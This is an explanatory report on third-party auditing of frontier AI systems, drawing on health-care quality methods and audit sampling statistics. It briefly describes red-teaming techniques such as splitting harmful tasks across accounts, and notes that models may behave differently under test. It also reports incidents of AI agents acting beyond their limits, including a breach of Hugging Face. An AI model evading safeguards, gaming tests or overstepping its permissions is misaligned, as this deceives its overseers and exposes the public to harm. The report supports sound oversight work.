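# Third-party auditing of frontier AI systems: standards, methods and the role of users and deployers

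## What a third-party audit of a frontier AI system is

A third-party audit of a frontier AI system is a structured check of the system, or of the company behind it, against stated criteria. The auditor is a body that neither built the system nor commissions it for its own use. Frontier AI systems are general-purpose systems among the most capable of their time, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. Businesses, governments and individuals rely on them but can inspect very little, because the companies keep the training data, the internal workings and much of the test record confidential, partly for good reasons such as security. Other fields have used independent examiners to address the same problem. Accountants check company books that investors never see, and laboratories test consumer products for buyers who can't test them themselves. In AI the practice is only a few years old,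 and writers still use its terms differently.

### The vocabulary, on one example

A developer (a company that builds and trains a model) might claim that its chatbot refuses to help with weapons. Nobody could check this claim as worded, because it doesn't specify which weapons, what counts as help, or how hard the person asking may try. A standard is a stated requirement, for example that the chatbot must give no practical help towards making a biological weapon. A criterion is the checkable form of a standard, for example that the version on sale must refuse at least 995 of 1,000 requests that the developer has never seen.

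An evaluation is a test or measurement of what a system can do or tends to do. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains that researchers typically put a series of questions or scenarios to the system and analyse its responses. Here the testers would send the 1,000 requests and count the refusals. If the testers drew the requests at random and the chatbot refused them all, the usual 95 per cent upper bound on its true failure rate would be about 3 divided by 1,000, or 0.3 per cent. At that rate, a service that received a million such requests would fail about 3,000 times. The bound does not cover requests unlike those in the set.

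Red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail, partly covers that gap. A red-teamer might invent a cover story, or split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces and send them from several accounts. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that academics demonstrated this splitting technique before investigators found it in real misuse. One successful attempt disproves the claim that the chatbot always refuses, but a run of failed attempts is much weaker evidence for that claim, because the result depends on the testers' skill and the system may be capable of worse behaviour than they find.

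An auditor uses such results as evidence and checks what they leave out, such as whether customers get the version that the testers saw, whether the same filters are switched on, and who at the company reads the alerts. The auditor then compares the evidence with the criterion and issues a finding, which is a conclusion on that one criterion with its evidence and limits. Assurance is the justified confidence that the finding can give people who cannot check for themselves, such as an insurer or a hospital buying the chatbot.

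Two audits of the same claim can therefore give very different assurance, depending on what the auditors saw and what they took on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose a four-step scale of assurance, the AI Assurance Levels. Auditors at the lowest level depend heavily on information from the company, while those at the highest could rule out serious deception by the company. The paper puts the best current practice at level 1 and treats levels 3 and 4 as not yet feasible.

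An audit standard is a rule for how auditors must work and report. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from an AI standard, which sets what a system or its vendor must do. A rule about how often a chatbot must refuse requests would be an AI standard. AEF-1, an early audit standard, is a set of minimum operating conditions that several evaluation organisations have adopted voluntarily. It includes questions about test conditions and conflicts of interest, and according to NPR it states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Passing an audit against a demanding AI standard would mean little if a weak audit standard let the auditor finish in one afternoon.

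Common usage is looser. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes evaluators as professionals who audit systems "on behalf of the companies that create them", without distinguishing testing from auditing. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" more broadly, to cover the analysis of organisations as well as systems, and use "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true.

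### Internal, contracted and fully external audits

In an internal audit, the developer's own staff examine its work. They can see everything, including versions of the model without safeguards, but their employer wants to launch the model. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to meet a release date. Manheim and colleagues warn that internal auditing easily turns into safety-washing, a show of safety with little substance.

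In a contracted audit, an outside body has an agreement with the developer about access, with or without payment. The auditors get early or deeper access and in return accept terms on confidentiality, timing and publication. In a fully external audit, there is no such agreement. The auditors work with the public product and published documents, as do groups that grade companies' safety policies from outside, such as the nonprofit SaferAI. They can publish what they like. In the weapons example, though, they might be unable to tell whether a refusal came from the model itself or from a filter placed in front of it, so they might not know whether a thief who copied the model would face any refusals. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators have only the access of an ordinary user.

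Some cases don't fit neatly into these types. A bank that tests a chatbot before buying it is evaluating it for its own use, so even a careful test is not a third-party audit. Outside red-teamers who attack a model with no stated criterion supply evidence for an audit but don't perform one. When OpenAI and Anthropic assessed each other's systems in 2025, neither had built the system it examined, so the exercise was technically third-party, but each company was judging a direct competitor and lacked the disinterest people expect of a third party. Government institutes that test models before release are publicly funded, but they also depend on the developer's consent for early access, so their work belongs with the contracted audits.

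### Auditing the company as well as the model

Brundage and colleagues published the fullest definition of frontier AI auditing in January 2026. They define an auditor's work as verifying what a developer claims about safety and security, and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require deep access to non-public information, under secure conditions. Evaluating against standards matters because a company can choose its claims. If it claims only that it "thought about safety" before release, an auditor can verify this and learn almost nothing.

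The definition covers developers whose systems perform at most a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of general benchmarks. It excludes companies that only use other firms' models, and it focuses on models whose weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, are unpublished. Auditors would look at deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and harms that arise from people's interactions with AI systems, such as emotional dependence. They would examine the developer's software, computing hardware and governance, including systems it uses only internally.

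Brundage and colleagues justify this broad scope as a way to avoid abstraction errors, the wrong conclusions people reach when they treat one part as the whole. In the case of the weapons claim, the public chatbot may refuse every request while staff use an internal version without refusals, or while poor security lets an outsider copy the weights and train the refusals away. An auditor who tested only the chatbot would report a pass. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues from the testers' side for the same scope, on the ground that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model. Apollo stands to gain from this argument because it evaluates models for a living and has been moving towards work inside developers, but readers can assess the argument without relying on Apollo's word.

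Brundage and colleagues checked their four risk categories against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms and failures. The categories covered every incident except those that involved no frontier system and those that did little damage. This is modest support, because the paper's scope already excludes those two kinds of incident and the database holds only incidents that became known. The paper also leaves out slower changes, such as the loss of skills among people who hand their analytical work to AI. Its nearly fifty authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would carry out such audits. These staff bring practical knowledge to the proposal and have an interest in its adoption.

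A narrower usage reserves "audit" for a check after the fact, in which auditors look at what a system in use has done to people and do not examine its design or its maker's practices. Manheim and colleagues come close to this sense when they mention "accountability audits focused on system outcomes" alongside safety work such as red-teaming. People care most about outcomes, and an auditor can often study them through complaints and incident records, without access to a company's secrets. But checking outcomes works badly for rare and extreme harms. If nobody has yet built a weapon with the chatbot's help, its refusals may be working, or nobody capable may have tried, and the first clear outcome could be a catastrophe. Manheim and colleagues add that tampering with training data can leave no visible trace in the finished model, so auditors must examine the process as well as the product, as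 inspectors do for medicines and nuclear plants. In the wider sense of "audit", reviews after an incident are one part among several.

Brundage and colleagues wrote that frontier AI auditing, by their wider definition, did not yet exist, and that they knew of no explicit outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report among the first level 1 audits. The report covered the risk that Anthropic's models might sabotage work. METR read the unredacted text, so it could state publicly whether the redactions were reasonable.

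### Who does the work, and with what means

The organisations that do this work are mostly small nonprofits with a speciality. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies what models can do on their own and whether people could lose control of them. Apollo Research concentrates on deception by models, Transluce on methods for looking inside a model, and SecureBio on biological risks. Eight organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 to agree on shared standards. Bak-Coleman, a critic of the group, counted twelve members by late November 2026 in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026). The main government bodies are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both of which have tested models before release. Commercial firms are increasingly involved too. The contractor Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for clients, and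 in September 2026 Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded assessor, an outside evaluator who works inside the developer with access close to that of its staff.

Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialised nonprofits and government institutes together employ only a few hundred people full-time on frontier AI. They give METR roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo 15 to 20. The UK institute reports over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and its American counterpart has far less. These figures are approximate and date from January 2026. METR has grown since then, and its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) lists new researchers, a chief operating officer and contractors who became employees.

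The sums of money differ even more. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) requested roughly $5 million for each of three main lines of work in 2026, or about $15 million in all. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year each. That money is for safety work in general, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they show the difference in scale between a leading independent evaluator and the companies around it. Evaluators also have a fraction of the developers' computing power, and they partly depend on developers for it. METR takes no funding from AI companies but uses a significant amount of free tokens, the units in which companies meter the use of their models. A small part of its income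 comes from a contract with the European AI Office. Most of the field's money comes from philanthropy and payments from developers.

Demand for these few people rose abruptly in 2026. Developers disclosed a series of incidents in which their systems acted outside the limits set for them, including the July breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, by OpenAI's agents. The White House preferred to let the industry police itself, Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, and the federal government did not respond with regulation. This left companies looking for outsiders whose word the public might accept. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in September to bring independent evaluators into the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea. On 29 September the heads of six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House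 that includes work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) says evaluators were in a sleepy corner of the industry two months earlier. OpenAI had signed agreements with four assessors, including Apollo and METR, by 16 November, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

Existing evaluators may not get all of this work. Some White House officials and AI executives told Curi that they see these evaluators as too close to the leading companies, which is one reason commercial firms are also being considered. Eric Syphard, head of AI at Booz Allen, one of those firms, complained to Curi that many evaluations measure only performance and omit, for instance, how often a model writes software with security holes.

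### The other parties, and two open questions

Besides developers and auditors, an audit concerns deployers, users and affected people, whose interests differ. A deployer is an organisation that uses someone else's AI system in its own work or product, such as a university that builds a chemistry tutor on the chatbot. A user is a person who operates or converses with the system, such as a student using the tutor. An affected person is anyone whose interests the system affects, whether or not they use it, which in the weapons example includes everyone a weapon could reach. The student loses something each time the tutor refuses a legitimate question about toxins, while a neighbour who has never used the tutor bears part of the risk if it answers the wrong person. Brundage and colleagues concentrate on developers because an improvement at that level carries through to every product built on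 the model, but they accept that someone must also assess systems in the settings where deployers use them.

Auditors of frontier systems have no settled standard to measure against. They could use a company's own policy, the law or industry best practice, but each provides little guidance for these systems. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that existing international standards for managing AI risk mainly address narrow systems, built for a single kind of task. Evaluators disagree about what makes a capability dangerous and often don't state what counts as a pass. An auditor checking the weapons claim, for example, would have no agreed threshold for how many refusals are enough.

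The other question is who should help set that figure and gather the evidence. Ziosi and colleagues name developers, deployers, regulators, standards bodies, researchers and third-party evaluators as the actors best placed to solve the field's open problems, but they don't list users or affected people. Manheim and colleagues count the public among the parties to an audit and want it to be continually involved in how audits develop, not just consulted once.

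## How health care measures quality, and what carries over to AI

Judging hospital care is much like the problem AI auditors face. Patients can't easily tell whether their treatment was good, because people sometimes recover after poor care or die after excellent care. Health researchers have spent decades developing ways to judge care from incomplete evidence and have tested whether outside checks improve it. Auditors of frontier AI could use some of these methods, but they lack some of the advantages health researchers have, such as thousands of similar hospitals to compare and reliable records of deaths.

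### Structure, process and outcome

In *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care* (1966, reprinted 2005), the physician Avedis Donabedian reviewed the methods of his time and divided the evidence about quality into three kinds. Structure covers the setting of care, such as equipment, staff qualifications and management. Process covers what clinicians do, such as the tests they order and their grounds for operating. Outcome covers what happens to the patient, such as recovery, disability or death. For a heart attack, having a cardiologist on duty at night is structure, giving the right drug promptly is process, and whether the patient survives is outcome. Berwick and Fox (2016), in a fiftieth-anniversary essay, call the article the most cited in its journal's history and warn that later writers often oversimplify it.

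Donabedian regarded outcomes as the ultimate test of care but gave several reasons not to rely on them alone. Many things besides treatment affect whether a patient recovers. Some outcomes take decades to appear. A high death rate suggests that something is wrong at a hospital but doesn't show where. What counts as a good outcome can even depend on how the patient lives. For example, doctors thought it good practice to fix a dislocated hip in a certain position, but this could cripple Navajo patients who spent much time sitting on the floor or in the saddle.

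Process evidence addresses more directly whether clinicians practise medicine properly, and reviewers can collect it without waiting for the outcome. But they need some prior agreement on what proper practice is, and they usually depend on written records, which may be wrong. Paul Lembcke, an early medical auditor, had experts re-examine the evidence behind diagnostic reports. One hospital's pathologist had reported an overgrowth of the womb lining in 60 to 65 per cent of tissue samples scraped from the womb, but the true figure was between 5 and 8 per cent.

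Structure is the easiest kind of evidence to inspect, but an inspector who relies on it has to assume that good facilities and staff lead to good care. *Evaluation of an aged care nurse practitioner service* restates the usual reading of the model, in which good structure makes good process more likely and good process makes good outcomes more likely. Donabedian treated these links as claims that researchers must test. He described care as a chain of events, each a means to the next, and wrote that every adjacent pair needs its own validation. The more links researchers skip, the weaker their conclusion about cause.

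Early tests of the links gave mixed results. In the studies of general practice that Donabedian reviewed, doctors with laboratory equipment and an appointment system provided better care, but those with an X-ray machine in the office did not. Hospital accreditation, which depended mainly on organisational standards, had no apparent relation to the quality of care in New York City. In *The quality of care. How can it be assessed?* (1988), Donabedian wrote that assessors need detailed information about the causal links before they begin. He added, in a passage quoted by the blog Healthcare Economist, that the strengths and weaknesses of clinical science limit any assessment of technical care. A reviewer who confirms that doctors gave a treatment learns little about quality if nobody knows whether the treatment works.

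### Explicit and implicit criteria

A reviewer who examines process can use implicit or explicit criteria. With implicit criteria, an expert reads the whole record and judges whether the care was good, without a written list. With explicit criteria, the reviewer checks the record against requirements written beforehand, for example that the doctor confirm a diagnosis of cirrhosis with a tissue sample. In AI, the requirement that a chatbot refuse 995 of 1,000 dangerous requests is an explicit criterion. A biosecurity expert who reads the chatbot's answers and judges whether they would help an attacker is using implicit criteria.

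Donabedian compared the two approaches in *Advantages and Limitations of Explicit Criteria* (1981). Explicit criteria are cheaper to apply because trained staff without a medical degree can extract the facts from a record. Clinicians know in advance what reviewers will look for, and anyone can challenge a requirement that seems wrong. An expert's unwritten judgement is harder to challenge unless the expert explains it in detail.

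The main objection is that a list may make reviewers more likely to agree with each other (reliability) but less likely to be right (validity). Technical steps are easier to write down than good communication with a patient, so lists tend to leave communication out. A short list sets a low standard, while a long one encourages doctors to order unnecessary tests. If a requirement is mistaken, every reviewer who follows it repeats the mistake. For these reasons Donabedian preferred expert review of the whole record, but he thought lists worked well as a screen to separate doubtful cases from those that were probably acceptable.

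Experts disagree too. In a study of hospital care for Teamsters' union members, which Donabedian described in 1966, two doctors rated the care in each case as optimal or less than optimal. They agreed on 78 per cent of cases at first and on 92 per cent after reconsidering their disagreements. In 11 of the 12 disagreements about general medical cases, the same doctor gave the lower rating.

Raters can disagree even when they share written definitions. In *A Structured Comparison of the Coalition for Health AI Responsible AI Guide* (2026), seven specialists used the same documents and a defined five-point scale to score two guides to trustworthy health-care AI. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.64 for the American guide and 0.47 for the South Korean one. Kappa is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree perfectly. On the Korean guide's core principles,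 two specialists gave a score of 3 and the other five gave a 5.

Reviewers who want a single score must also decide how much each item counts. Donabedian found that these weights were arbitrary. One research group gave medical record-keeping 2 points out of 107, while another gave it 30 out of 100, so a good doctor with untidy notes would have scored much lower in the second study.

*CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test for AI systems that investigate patients' records and reach a verdict, applies a similar method to AI. A board of clinicians writes the required actions, which have positive weights, and the prohibited ones, which have negative weights. The process score is

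$$S = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\text{weight of required actions done} - \text{weight of prohibited actions done}}{\text{total weight of applicable required actions}}\right)$$

If the required actions have weights of 3, 1 and 1, a system that does all three but also commits a prohibited action with a weight of 2 gets (5 − 2) / 5, or 0.6. A system that does only the most important action and nothing prohibited gets 3 / 5, which is also 0.6. The score doesn't distinguish a prohibited action from incomplete work. Donabedian noted that one vital error can make care disastrous even when most of its parts are good. *CliniCARE-Bench* therefore also reports defect-free accuracy, to identify systems that reach the right verdict but do something prohibited on the way.

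### The clinical audit cycle

In a clinical audit, clinicians try to improve their own work by setting a criterion, measuring practice against it, changing what falls short and measuring again. Suppose a hospital requires doctors to give antibiotics within an hour to patients with a suspected severe infection. Staff check 200 records and find that 60 per cent of patients received the drug in time. They trace many of the delays to a rule that nurses must wait for a second signature at night. The hospital drops the rule, and in the next 200 records the figure is 75 per cent. Without the second measurement, the staff would not have known whether they had fixed the problem.

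In his later work on monitoring, Donabedian distinguished finding a pattern from explaining it. In the antibiotics example, staff who stopped at the 60 per cent figure might have sent everyone on a training course and left the signature rule in place. He saw monitoring as a form of professional accountability rather than policing. A third-party audit mainly serves outsiders, but the auditor can also measure again later.

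*Audit and feedback* (2026), the latest edition of a review by Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical research, covers 292 randomised trials of the cycle. In these trials, health professionals, mostly doctors, received measurements of their own performance. In the 177 trials that compared feedback with no feedback and recorded whether professionals followed the desired practice, the median improvement was 2.7 percentage points, and the middle half of the results ranged from no improvement to 8.6 points. An average that gave larger trials more weight was 6.2 points (95 per cent confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2). If doctors had followed a criterion on 600 of 1,000 occasions, a gain of 6.2 points would raise that to 662.

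Feedback had larger effects where performance was poor to begin with. It also seemed to work better when it concerned a person's own practice rather than a team's, compared that practice with that of the best performers, involved a trusted local colleague and included a plan for improvement. Repeated feedback was associated with smaller effects, which surprised the reviewers. These patterns come from comparisons between trials that differed in other ways, so they are less certain than the overall effect. The reviewers rated 39 per cent of the trials at high risk of bias, and their analysis includes only studies published up to June 2020.

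The trials measured improvements in what professionals did, so patients may have gained more or less than the figures suggest. The results suggest that an AI audit finding addressed to a whole company may change little, and that auditors should give it, with a specific remedy, to the team that can fix the fault. Engineers may not respond to feedback as doctors do, but developers could test this cheaply.

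### Risk adjustment

Comparing hospitals by death rates can mislead if their patients differ. Suppose two hospitals, North and South, each treat 1,000 patients a year.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among high-risk patients | 64 of 800 (8%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| Deaths among low-risk patients | 2 of 200 (1%) | 16 of 800 (2%) |
| All deaths | 66 of 1,000 (6.6%) | 36 of 1,000 (3.6%) |

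North has the lower death rate for both groups of patients, so a patient of either kind would do better there. But its overall rate is almost twice as high, because most of its patients arrive in worse condition.

Risk adjustment corrects for this. Analysts first estimate how many deaths an average hospital would have with each hospital's patients. If the national death rates are 9 per cent for high-risk patients and 1.5 per cent for low-risk ones, the expected number is 72 + 3 = 75 for North and 18 + 12 = 30 for South. Analysts then divide actual deaths by expected deaths. The ratio is 66 / 75 = 0.88 for North, which is better than average, and 36 / 30 = 1.20 for South, which is worse.

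The method can adjust only for recorded differences. If North's patients were also poorer or frailer in ways that its records omit, the ratio would make North look worse than it is. A hospital can also improve its ratio without improving its care by recording more of its patients as high-risk.

### What outside checking has achieved

Many American hospitals pay a private organisation, most often the Joint Commission, to inspect and accredit them. Others rely on a review by a state agency. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 state-reviewed ones, using the records of more than 4.2 million patients over 65 (Reuters, *Hospital accreditation not linked to patient outcomes in U.S*, 2018). It found no difference in death rates. Accredited hospitals had slightly fewer patients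 return within 30 days (Commins, *Patient Outcomes No Better For Joint Commission–Accredited Hospitals Than Peers*, 2018). The 2,847 hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did no better than those accredited by other private bodies.

Inspectors had reviewed the hospitals in both groups, so these results suggest that one kind of inspection works about as well as the other, not that outside checks are useless. The study was observational, so hospitals that seek accreditation may differ from the rest in ways the researchers could not measure. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes*, a smaller study, compares hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission with those accredited by a rival, DNV, and its results are similar. Of 24 outcomes, only deaths from heart failure differed significantly, and chance alone would produce about one such difference in 24 tests at the usual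 5 per cent threshold.

Pellegrini (2019), in *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus*, objected that Lam and colleagues had used the wrong measures, since accreditation is meant to improve only some aspects of care. He cited a tally of 170 published studies, of which 135 favoured accreditation and 4 were negative. Such a tally counts weak and strong studies equally, and researchers are less likely to publish a study that finds no effect. His point about measures is stronger, because accreditation does seem to be associated with better processes of care. *Hospital Performance Trends on National Quality Measures* (Schmaltz, Williams and colleagues, 2011) compared hospitals on 16 measures of whether patients received recommended care, and accredited hospitals did better on most of them. Most of the authors worked for the Joint Commission, although the data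 were largely public.

Studies from other countries disagree about whether accreditation improves patient outcomes. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a review of published research, covers 24 studies of clinical outcomes; 15 found benefits and 5 found none. The studies in the review that linked accreditation to fewer deaths came from only two programmes, one American and one Danish. *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases* found that deaths from heart attack and stroke fell in South Korean hospitals after they gained accreditation. It compared the same hospitals before and after, so better treatments introduced in those years could explain part of the fall.

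*Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* used a design that better separates the effect of accreditation from existing trends. It found no significant overall improvement, and deaths in hospital rose. The researchers considered whether accredited hospitals had begun to receive sicker patients, which would be a problem of risk adjustment. But deaths also rose among heart-attack patients, who are all severely ill, so the cause remains unclear.

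Inspections can also improve care only while inspectors are present. *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) covers 1,984 hospitals that the Joint Commission inspected between 2008 and 2012. Patients admitted during an inspection were slightly less likely to die than those admitted in the three weeks before and after it. Each hospital was compared with itself and didn't know the date in advance, so differences between patients are unlikely to explain the result. Staff probably took more care while inspectors were watching, in which case the inspectors saw better care than patients usually receive.

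Randomised evidence on inspection is scarce. Cochrane's *Can third-party inspections of whether healthcare organisations are fulfilling mandatory standards improve care* found only two studies that met its criteria and reached no firm conclusion. In the first study, only one of eight quality indicators improved significantly, and it measured nurses' perception of care. The second examined an English programme of infection inspections and found no significant effect on rates of MRSA, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics. Governments have inspected hospitals for decades with little good evidence that inspection helps patients. An AI regulator could avoid this lack of evidence by introducing audits in stages, so that researchers can compare companies or products before and after audits begin.

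### A safeguard against biological misuse, seen through the model

Suppose the developer in the weapons example protects its chatbot with a filter, a separate program that reads each conversation and blocks requests for help with biological weapons. Staff review the filter's alerts and can close accounts. An auditor could collect the following evidence.

| Kind | Evidence | What it leaves unproved |
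|---|---|---|
| Structure | A written policy; biosecurity specialists on the staff; a filter on every route by which customers reach the model | That the filter recognises dangerous requests, or that anyone acts on its alerts |
| Process | The share of planted test requests that the filter blocks; the time staff take to review alerts; a second expert's opinion on a sample of their decisions | That these steps would stop a capable attacker who words requests differently or uses another source |
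| Outcome | Confirmed attempts to make a weapon with the chatbot's help; reports from police and health authorities | That the safeguard is the reason for a lack of attacks |

The auditor can test the link between structure and process directly by planting dangerous requests. Suppose the filter raises an alert for 190 of 200 planted requests, but staff review only 95 of those alerts within the one day that the policy allows. Fewer than half of the planted requests then receive a timely review. An auditor who inspected only structure would find nothing missing, because the developer has both a filter and a review team.

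Planted requests show what the safeguard can do, which may differ from what it does in ordinary use. Donabedian similarly distinguished the capacity to provide good care, which researchers could study in invented test cases, from the care that patients actually receive. To assess ordinary use, the auditor would need a random sample of real conversations, including some that raised no alert. Very few real conversations will contain serious attempts to make a weapon, so the auditor also needs the planted requests.

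The link between process and outcome is much harder to establish. Blocking a request prevents harm only if the answer would have helped the attacker and the attacker could not easily find it elsewhere. Researchers could study part of this by asking volunteers to plan a harmless laboratory task of similar difficulty, some with the unfiltered model and some with only a search engine. If the model made no difference, even a filter that worked well would prevent little harm. The more the model helped, the more each missed request would matter. But volunteers are not determined attackers, and success at a harmless task might not carry over to a weapon.

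An absence of attacks is very weak evidence that the safeguard works. Suppose the chance of an attack with the chatbot's help is 1 per cent a year without a filter and 0.5 per cent with one. The chance of seeing no attack in two years is then about 98 per cent without the filter and 99 per cent with it, so two years without an attack hardly help an auditor tell whether the filter halves the risk or does nothing. Account closures are more common than attacks, but a rise from 10 to 30 could mean either more misuse or better detection.

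The table also leaves out how the safeguard affects legitimate users. Donabedian complained that most studies of his day defined quality too narrowly, as the technical management of illness. An auditor who looks only at dangerous requests would give a perfect score to a filter that blocks every question about biology. The process evidence should also include the share of legitimate questions, such as the chemistry student's about toxins, that the filter blocks.

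### Where frontier AI differs from a hospital

Proposals for AI auditing, including that of Manheim and colleagues, have mostly drawn on fields other than hospital care. Brundage and colleagues compare AI auditing with financial auditing, product-testing laboratories and penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a computer system with the owner's permission. *CliniCARE-Bench* is closer to Donabedian's approach because it scores process separately from outcome, but it tests AI systems on clinical cases, not a developer's safeguards. Using the three kinds of evidence to audit a misuse safeguard therefore extends Donabedian's model in a way that still needs testing.

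Comparisons between hospitals depend on having many hospitals to compare. Lam and colleagues studied 4,400, while only a handful of companies develop frontier systems, and those companies differ in size, products and customers. No statistical method could reliably separate the effect of an audit from those differences. But a single developer handles millions of conversations, so auditors can measure process precisely within one company. They could also use risk adjustment to compare how often two chatbots give wrong medical advice, if they first sort the questions by difficulty. Otherwise a chatbot popular with doctors might look worse because doctors ask harder questions.

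Good results on one kind of task may not extend to another. In the Teamsters study, care was optimal in 31 per cent of general medical cases but in all nine eye cases. Likewise, an auditor who finds that a chatbot refuses requests about chemical weapons should not assume that it refuses requests about biological weapons. Unlike a hospital's doctors, all copies of a chatbot share the same model, so an attacker who finds one weakness may be able to use it against every copy.

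Hospitals also know most of their important outcomes, since official records show who died and when. It is possible to collect similar records on common harms from AI, such as faulty code or bad medical advice, and hospitals that buy AI tools are well placed to do so. For a catastrophe that has never happened, auditors have to rely on structure and process, and they can't check how either relates to the outcome. The accreditation studies are a warning, because researchers with millions of patient records still can't agree on whether compliance with standards saves lives.

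Medicine also differs from AI in its professional norms, although these are less settled than they may appear. Donabedian distinguished normative standards, which come from expert knowledge of good practice, from empirical standards, which come from what practitioners achieve. Normative standards depend on agreement among experts, and AI auditors have little. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of the literature on AI audits, finds that 69 per cent of the documents assess technical performance, 22 per cent safety and 21 per cent security. Some of this variation is reasonable because the audits had different purposes, but it leaves auditors without a common list of what to examine.

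Without agreed norms, auditors may fall back on empirical standards and compare each developer with the best of its competitors. Such a standard is realistic because at least one company already meets it, but with so few developers, even the best may be inadequate. In a related case, a group of medical researchers had required doctors to test the husband's fertility before operating on a woman for a certain ovarian condition. The group dropped the requirement after finding that no doctor had met it. An AI auditor could likewise drop a requirement to test safeguards against skilled attackers if no developer met it.

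Frontier systems also change much faster than hospitals. One researcher whom Donabedian quoted thought that no written medical standard would remain adequate for five years. Brundage and colleagues warn that some of an AI audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks. They propose periodic reviews of slow-changing matters such as governance, new reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and continuous automated checks of the system's behavior. Much of the structural evidence can therefore last longer than the process evidence, which auditors must keep collecting. Fast change also complicates the audit cycle, because if a developer repairs its filter and releases a new model in the same month, either change could explain a better score. The auditor can isolate the filter's effect by running the old and new filters with the same model on the same unseen requests.

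Unlike diseases, attackers study safeguards and look for gaps. A filter that blocked 95 per cent of planted requests in March may block a far smaller share of dangerous requests in June, even if the developer has changed nothing, because attackers have shared a new way to word them. This weakens one advantage of explicit criteria, which is that everyone can read them in advance. An auditor can publish the criterion but keep the test requests secret, and must replace those requests as attackers learn. The system may also behave differently during a test, much as hospital staff seem to take more care during an inspection.

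## How audits check and enforce an existing standard

In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether a company or its system meets an existing standard. The auditor can't fine the company or stop a release, so a finding changes little until the company, a regulator, a court, a customer or an insurer acts on it.

### From standard to finding

Most large developers publish a safety framework, a document that sets out which dangers they test for and how they will respond. Suppose the developer of the chatbot in the weapons example promises in its framework that the chatbot will give no practical help towards a biological weapon, and that a safety committee will review the test results before every release. These two promises are the standard that an audit would check.

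The auditor then turns each promise into a criterion. For the first, it might be that the version on sale gives a usable answer to fewer than 1 per cent of English-language requests for help growing a dangerous germ. For the second, it might be that the committee's minutes record a decision, dated before the release, that refers to the final test results.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors record a plan before they begin testing. The plan would name the question, the system version, the intended use, the affected people, the methods and the evidence needed. Auditors would have to justify any later change to it. Without such a plan, an auditor under pressure could lower the pass mark after seeing the results.

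The auditor then examines the evidence. Suppose the chatbot refuses every test request, but the minutes show that the committee met four days after the release. The company has broken its second promise, even though the model passed every test.

The auditor reports a finding on each criterion. Kalkar and colleagues want "insufficient evidence" to be a possible result alongside pass and fail, so that a company gains nothing by withholding records. They would also limit each finding to the version, uses and conditions the auditor examined. A pass for an English-language chatbot would not cover a later version or the same model used in a laboratory robot. The company could dispute a finding or fix the fault. After a fix, the auditor would retest the system and check that nothing else had broken.

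### What a sample can prove

Suppose the auditor sends 300 requests, drawn independently and at random from the type that the criterion describes, and the chatbot refuses them all. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this result is

$$(1-p)^{300}$$

If the chatbot fails 1 per cent of the time, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 test requests is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent, and at higher failure rates it is smaller. An auditor who sees no failures can therefore state with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate for requests of this type is below about 1 per cent. This means that auditors using this method would clear a system that fails 1 per cent of the time or more in at most about one audit in twenty, not that this particular chatbot has a 95 per cent probability of being safe.

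Even a few failures weaken the conclusion considerably, and stricter limits need many more tests.

| Independent tests | Failures | Upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

Good systems can also fail an audit that allows no failures. A chatbot that fails once in 1,000 requests, a tenth of the rate the criterion allows, would still have a 26 per cent chance of at least one failure in 300 tests. An auditor could reduce this risk by planning more tests and allowing for a failure, for example at most one in about 475 tests.

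The calculation also assumes independent tests. If the auditor writes 30 requests and rewords each one ten times, the chatbot may treat all ten versions alike. The 300 tests then carry little more information than 30, and a clean result supports a limit of only about 10 per cent. If the auditor instead divides 300 requests equally among three kinds of weapon, each kind gets only 100 tests, and a clean result supports a limit of about 3 per cent for each.

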